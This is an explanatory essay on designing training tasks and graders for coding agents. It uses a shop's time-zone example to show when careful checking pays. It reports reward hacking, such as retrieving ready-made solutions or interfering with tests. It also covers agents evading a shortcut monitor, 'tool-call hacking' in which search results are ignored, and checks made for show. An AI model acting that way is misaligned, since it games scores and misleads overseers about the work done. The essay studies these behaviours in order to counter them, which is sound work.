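A developer can also combine the two approaches by starting with mostly short tasks and gradually increasing the share of long ones. The early stages then include a few tasks in which reading helps a lot, and the later stages keep enough short tasks for the agent to learn when it doesn't. None of these experiments compared such a blend with a strict sequence.

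### When each order is the better choice

The best starting point for choosing the order is the agent's success rate on full-length tasks. If the rate is 20%, only about a tenth of groups of ten attempts would have no successes, so the developer can reasonably train on full tasks from the beginning. If it is 7%, about half of the groups would have none, and shorter tasks make better use of the computation, provided that they leave room for careful work and exercise some of the same skills. The agent still needs to train on longer tasks afterwards, because practice on single problems did little to improve performance on chains of problems.

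A low turn limit is a poor substitute for a shorter task. It makes sense when a weak agent wastes most of its turns and the limit still leaves enough turns for a careful solution. A developer who doesn't know how many turns that takes can base the limit on the length of successful attempts, with a high minimum, but should first check that those attempts didn't succeed merely because the tasks could be solved by rushing.

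Starting near the end of a task is most promising when the agent finds the right information but then fails to use it. This requires recordings of successful runs that include good reading, and an environment that the developer can restore to a state partway through the task. If either is missing, or if the recorded solutions are mostly guesses, the agent needs to start from the beginning.

Mixing short and long tasks is better when the agent already succeeds sometimes at every length and will face both small and large fixes once finished. Mixing is also safer when the short tasks carry an unavoidable penalty that discourages reading, because the long tasks counteract it while the agent still reads often enough for training to reinforce the habit.

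## Tasks and graders that make careful work pay

A training schedule can't teach an agent to check its assumptions if guessing scores just as well. Longer tasks don't solve this by themselves. An agent that corrects spelling mistakes in 200 unrelated files may need hundreds of turns, yet nothing it does in one file affects the next. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) gives the example of changing the colours throughout a large financial workbook, which could take an analyst days by hand but which an agent could do with one short script.

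A long task teaches an agent to be careful only if early carelessness has consequences that the grader measures. As in the example of the sales dates, the value of a reliable check is $qd$ minus the effort of checking, where $q$ is the chance that the agent's assumption is false and $d$ is the score it would lose by not finding out. The task's designer controls both $q$ and $d$, and $d$ can be zero even in a long task.

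### One task in two versions

Suppose the sales come from a shop in New York. The agent must report each day's sales, then use the report to list the days when sales and bank deposits don't match. The till records the local time of each sale, but the database doesn't give the time zone. The agent could learn it from the till's settings file. If it doesn't check, it may assume the times are in UTC, as they are in many programs, and subtract five hours to get New York winter time.

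In one version of the task, the shop is open from 9:00 to 17:00. An agent that wrongly guesses that the timestamps are in UTC moves every sale five hours earlier. The earliest sales move to 4:00, so no sale changes date. Every daily total is still right, so the agent passes.

In the other version, the shop stays open until 2:00. The same guess moves a 1:30 sale to 20:30 the previous evening. This makes the daily totals wrong, and therefore the list of disagreements, so the guess fails.

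The two versions have the same prompt, code and number of steps, but they produce very different training signals. For example, in a group of 20 attempts, ten might read the settings file and ten might guess, with a 90% chance of success when the dates are right and 10% when they are wrong. With the daytime shop, nine of each ten pass on average, so each set's advantages add up to zero, and any length penalty would favour guessing. With the late-night shop, an average of nine of the ten that read the file pass, but only one of the ten that guess. GRPO then gives the attempts that read the file a total advantage of +8, and the others −8.

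The designer also needs versions of the late-night task in which the database does use UTC, with nothing to reveal this before the agent looks. Otherwise, the agent could learn to assume that the database doesn't use UTC instead of checking.

### Building consequences into a task

Later stages of a task should depend on earlier choices. Garg contrasts inspecting separate code files, which several agents could do at once, with investigating a fault through dashboards and logs, where one misread result can misdirect every later step. How much this matters depends on the scoring. If five independent stages each count for a fifth of the score, a false assumption in the first loses 0.2. If the other four use its output, the same mistake can lose the whole score. With a 20% chance of error, a check then saves an expected 0.20 of the score instead of 0.04, before subtracting the effort of checking.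 If all five stages share a single pass-or-fail score, the error loses everything in either case, so dependence adds much less.

Garg also describes a form of partial credit that works against this. As in a school exam, the grader gives credit for later steps that follow soundly from a wrong early answer. This helps an agent that would otherwise score zero on nearly every attempt, but it cuts the score lost to the early error back to 0.2. A designer who uses it to get training started has good reason to phase it out.

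*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training a family of models, describes a way to produce many dependent tasks. Agents repeatedly elaborate a software task, widen the changes it requires, add dependencies between components, and write tests for the resulting behaviour. The report does not compare these tasks with equally long tasks without the dependencies.

Some of the facts needed for a task should be missing from the prompt but available in the environment. They should also be hard to recall from pretraining, which makes a famous open-source project a poor choice. The assumption an agent would make without looking should be plausible, but false often enough to matter. For example, if the agent has to discover that a shop's till records sales in local time, a column called "local_time" would give the answer away. The hidden fact should also be realistic, because discovering a convention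 that no real till uses would teach the agent nothing useful.

Hidden tests can then check behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, such as how the code handles sales after midnight. This is fair only if a careful agent could work out the requirement. Here it could, because the prompt asks for daily totals and the settings file gives the time zone. A test that requires an unstated column heading would be unfair, since an agent could pass it only by luck.

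Unfair tests are a problem in training sets. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes tests that checked something unrelated to the stated task and others that expected a typo in the output. The team built an agent that screens tasks by reading the instructions and tests and exploring the code. Measured against human labels, the agent's best F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was about 95% for judging whether the instructions were clear but only 81% for judging whether the tests matched them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt solved, so a task with a zero success rate may be faulty rather than just hard.

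Xiaomi removes or revises tests that check requirements missing from the specification. For each task, an auditing agent also compares four attempts with the stated requirements to look for wrong solutions that passed and right ones that failed. A designer of hidden tests can use the same audit, but the auditor must count facts in the environment as part of the specification, because an auditor that read only the prompt might delete the midnight test.

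### Making tests useful after the first submission

A designer can reward tests that mainly help a later maintainer by putting the later change in the same episode. After the agent submits its report, a follow-up request might add a second shop in another time zone, and the final score would cover both requests. A midnight test from the first stage could then catch a mistake in the second, while an outdated test would hinder the agent.

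Agents seem to need this incentive. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that proposed code changes made with agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests than those made without them. It recommends explicitly asking agents to review the tests linked to the code they change. Tasks with follow-up requests could instead use the outcome to reward agents for maintaining tests.

An easier substitute is to break the code on purpose. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing, checks whether an agent's tests catch deliberately broken code, so tests that only add bulk earn no credit. Stronger models wrote fewer tests but targeted them more precisely. A designer could also run the tests on a different correct solution, to penalise those that would fail after a harmless change. Such tests are a realistic worry, because Chen and colleagues found that more than half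 of the assertions in agents' test files check for one exact value.

### What a test of the final code leaves out

An agent that correctly guesses that a database uses UTC may submit the same code as one that read the settings file. Tests of that code can't distinguish the two agents, so the one that guessed also gets full credit.

The same limitation allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing the intended work, for example by finding a ready-made solution or interfering with the tests. In the Qwen team's training data, agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts, so an outcome reward would tend to reinforce this behaviour.

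The team therefore added a monitor to reinforcement learning:

1. It records each attempt's commands, network access, file edits and final patch.
2. It compares the record with a list of suspicious ways of obtaining information.
3. If it finds a match, it penalises the tokens involved.
4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list.

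The next table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The total pass rate is the sum of the first two rows.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Shortcut detected, whether or not the attempt passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

Monitoring lowered the total pass rate by nearly eight points and raised the rate of apparently honest passes by twenty points. A developer who saw only the test results would have chosen the agent trained without monitoring. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while honest performance fell sharply.

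An honest pass here means only that the monitor found nothing. The agent trained against that monitor, so it may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The monitor also flags illegitimate sources of information but not skipped checks, so it would count a lucky guess about the time zone as honest.

For tasks that require a whole software project, *The Verification Horizon* uses an agent as the grader, because fixed tests cannot cover every reasonable design. The team tried several sets of instructions on 104 such tasks, with up to four candidate projects for each. A grader can neglect testing much as the agent it scores can, and at first this one often judged code by reading it without running anything. When told to run tests, it picked the best candidate on 57.9% of tasks. Further instructions to try the whole program, leave the code unmodified and read only the parts it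 needed raised this to 67.4%, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%. The strongest of the four models tested reached about 70%.

The team claims more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, because stronger agents find more of the gaps between the score and what people want. The late decline in the unmonitored run supports this claim for one model and one kind of reward, but can't establish it for every grader.

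### Checks made for show

If a grader rewards visible diligence, the agent may learn to look diligent. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents that answer questions by searching. These agents often get one reward for correctly formatted tool calls and another for a correct answer. An agent can earn both by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory, which the paper calls tool-call hacking.

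They looked for two signs of it, which were reliance on a single tool and reasoning that doesn't change when the search results do. When they gave one conventionally trained agent extra tools, web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and it almost stopped opening the pages it found. In another test, they replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". A conventionally trained agent often carried on as if it had found the information, while one trained with their method noted that the result was useless and tried another tool.

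One training method makes the agent state after every tool call whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. The system then alters the results and measures the probability that the agent would call the altered version helpful. If the agent had called the originals helpful, the system replaces the cited evidence with irrelevant text and rewards a fall in that probability. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent had called them unhelpful, the system inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise. It also rewards valid citations, answers supported by the cited evidence, and correctness.

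On MuSiQue, a model judge accepted 34.1% of the resulting agent's answers and 26.5% of those from a conventionally trained agent with the same sources. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the first agent's score on biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, and a conventional agent's from 38.9 to 31.8. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of altering evidence, because the method also includes GPT-5 demonstrations and several other rewards.

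One weakness of this reward is that it depends on what the agent reports about the evidence, not on what it does next. Another is that the inserted passage may be false, so an agent meant to check facts can be rewarded for trusting a plausible falsehood.

Ma and colleagues exclude coding tools because their effects are easier to observe. But a coding agent can still run a test that could never fail, and some recent evidence suggests that many agent-written tests do little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes in which agents tried to make software faster. Agents changed a test in 37% of these fixes, but only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. The study also re-ran 30 fixes that projects had accepted and found that nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The accompanying tests could not have shown whether a fix improved performance.

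*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely to add mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. Mocks help test one part in isolation, but a test that mocks the database will not reveal that the real one uses local time.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning caused these habits. It is also hard to prove that a given set of tests was unnecessary. In the prompting experiment by Chen and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to create test files, but the data are compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points in its success rate.

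### Three ways to reward a check

A developer can pay for the check itself, pay for using its result, or pay only for an outcome that depends on it. To compare them, suppose a check takes effort worth 0.01 and either bonus is worth 0.10. An empty check means reading the settings file and ignoring it. When the time zone matters, the agent's guess is wrong 20% of the time, as before. The average scores are:

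| Reward | Time zone matters: guess | Empty check | Used check | Time zone irrelevant: guess | Empty check | Used check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Bonus for checking | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bonus for using the result | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Rewarding the agent for checking makes an empty check score better than no check. Rewarding it for using the check's result removes that incentive, but still encourages it to check when the answer cannot matter. Only the outcome reward favours checking in tasks where the answer can matter and skipping it in tasks where it cannot. However, the agent learns slowly from final scores, especially if it seldom checks or seldom succeeds.

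To test whether a coding agent used the result of a check, a training system could return to the moment after the check, alter the result, and see whether the agent writes different code. If the real settings file confirms the agent's assumption that times are in UTC, the altered file would specify local time. An agent that relied on the file would change its date conversion, so its check would earn the bonus even though it only confirmed the assumption. Most of the replay methods instead measure whether the check changed the final score, so a confirming check usually earns nothing. Altering the result requires an extra run, but the run is short if the agent's next edit shows whether it used the result.

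Xiaomi combines outcomes with a judgement of behaviour on some coding tasks that its agents usually pass. A grader scores the quality of the solution and the way the agent worked, including how it verified the result, and the training system multiplies these by the test result:

$$R=R^{\text{test}}\times S^{\text{solution}}\times S^{\text{behaviour}}$$

A passing attempt with a solution score of 0.9 earns 0.81 if its behaviour score is 0.9, and 0.45 if its behaviour score is 0.5. A failed attempt earns nothing, however many checks it made. An agent therefore can't earn reward from checks alone, but an impressive-looking check can still raise the score of a passing attempt. The ablation in *MiMo-V2.6* tests a different grading method, which ranks passing solutions against each other, so the benefit of the behaviour score remains unknown.

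The best basis for training is therefore a set of tasks whose outcomes depend on checking. If the agent checks too rarely to learn from these tasks, a temporary bonus for using the results of its checks could help, as long as the developer removes it before the agent learns to check everything. *Proof-of-Use* makes a similar transition automatically. As answers become more accurate, it shifts the weight in its reward from whether the evidence supports the answer to whether the answer is correct.

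### What the builders of training tasks report

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments for Epoch AI, a research institute. Interviewees reported growing demand for longer tasks and consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality. Several wanted agents to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, so that the agents would have some successes to learn from.

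The sellers have a commercial interest. Tasks typically sold for $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks could reach $20,000, and contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Garg is the chief executive of Theta Software, which builds such tasks. He promotes its finance tasks by saying they take people 15 hours on average, and he questions whether rival benchmarks are long enough. The concern about reward hacking is more credible because researchers at laboratories, who are potential buyers, share it. Neither source reports an experiment showing that tasks with consequences make agents more careful.

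One interviewee suggested discarding a task once agents pass it about 70% of the time, which could undo this design. In the late-night shop tasks, an agent that always guesses UTC passes 90% of the tasks that use UTC and 10% of the others. The rule would discard all the UTC tasks and keep only the others, which would teach an agent to assume local time. The designer should keep matched tasks together, even when one of them looks too easy.

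### Testing whether an agent has learned when to check

An agent that checks the time zone in every task may have learned a routine rather than when to check. A researcher can test this by varying the odds that the agent's assumption about the time zone is false and seeing whether it checks more often when those odds are higher. The agent needs information about the odds, such as a note in the prompt that 5% of the company's tills record local time.

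The check must also take enough effort that skipping it is sometimes right. If confirming the time zone takes eight turns, at 0.01 each, the gain is $0.8q-0.08$. Checking then pays only when the chance of a false assumption is above 10%:

| Chance that the assumption is false | Average gain from checking |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.07 |
| 5% | −0.04 |
| 20% | +0.08 |
| 50% | +0.32 |

An agent that weighs the odds should check rarely in the first two conditions and usually in the last two. An agent with a fixed habit, which current agents may have, will check about equally often in all four. With 50 tasks in each condition, a rise in checking from 30% to 60% would be about three standard errors, enough to distinguish the two patterns.

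The researcher can also hold the odds at 20% and vary the stakes by changing the shop's opening hours stated in the prompt. The agent should run the check for a shop that closes at 2:00 but not for one that closes at 17:00. Altering the result of the check in some runs would show whether the agent acts on it.

The closest existing result comes from *Proof-of-Use*. Its agent changed its mix of tools between subjects and when new tools became available, although the training didn't directly reward this. The agent was therefore somewhat flexible in choosing where to look, but the experiment didn't vary how likely it was to be wrong without looking.

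The test should include assumptions that never appeared in training. For example, an agent trained on time zones could be given a column of prices that might be in dollars or cents, with the same four sets of odds. If it also checks more as the odds rise in this task, it has learned more than a rule about time zones.
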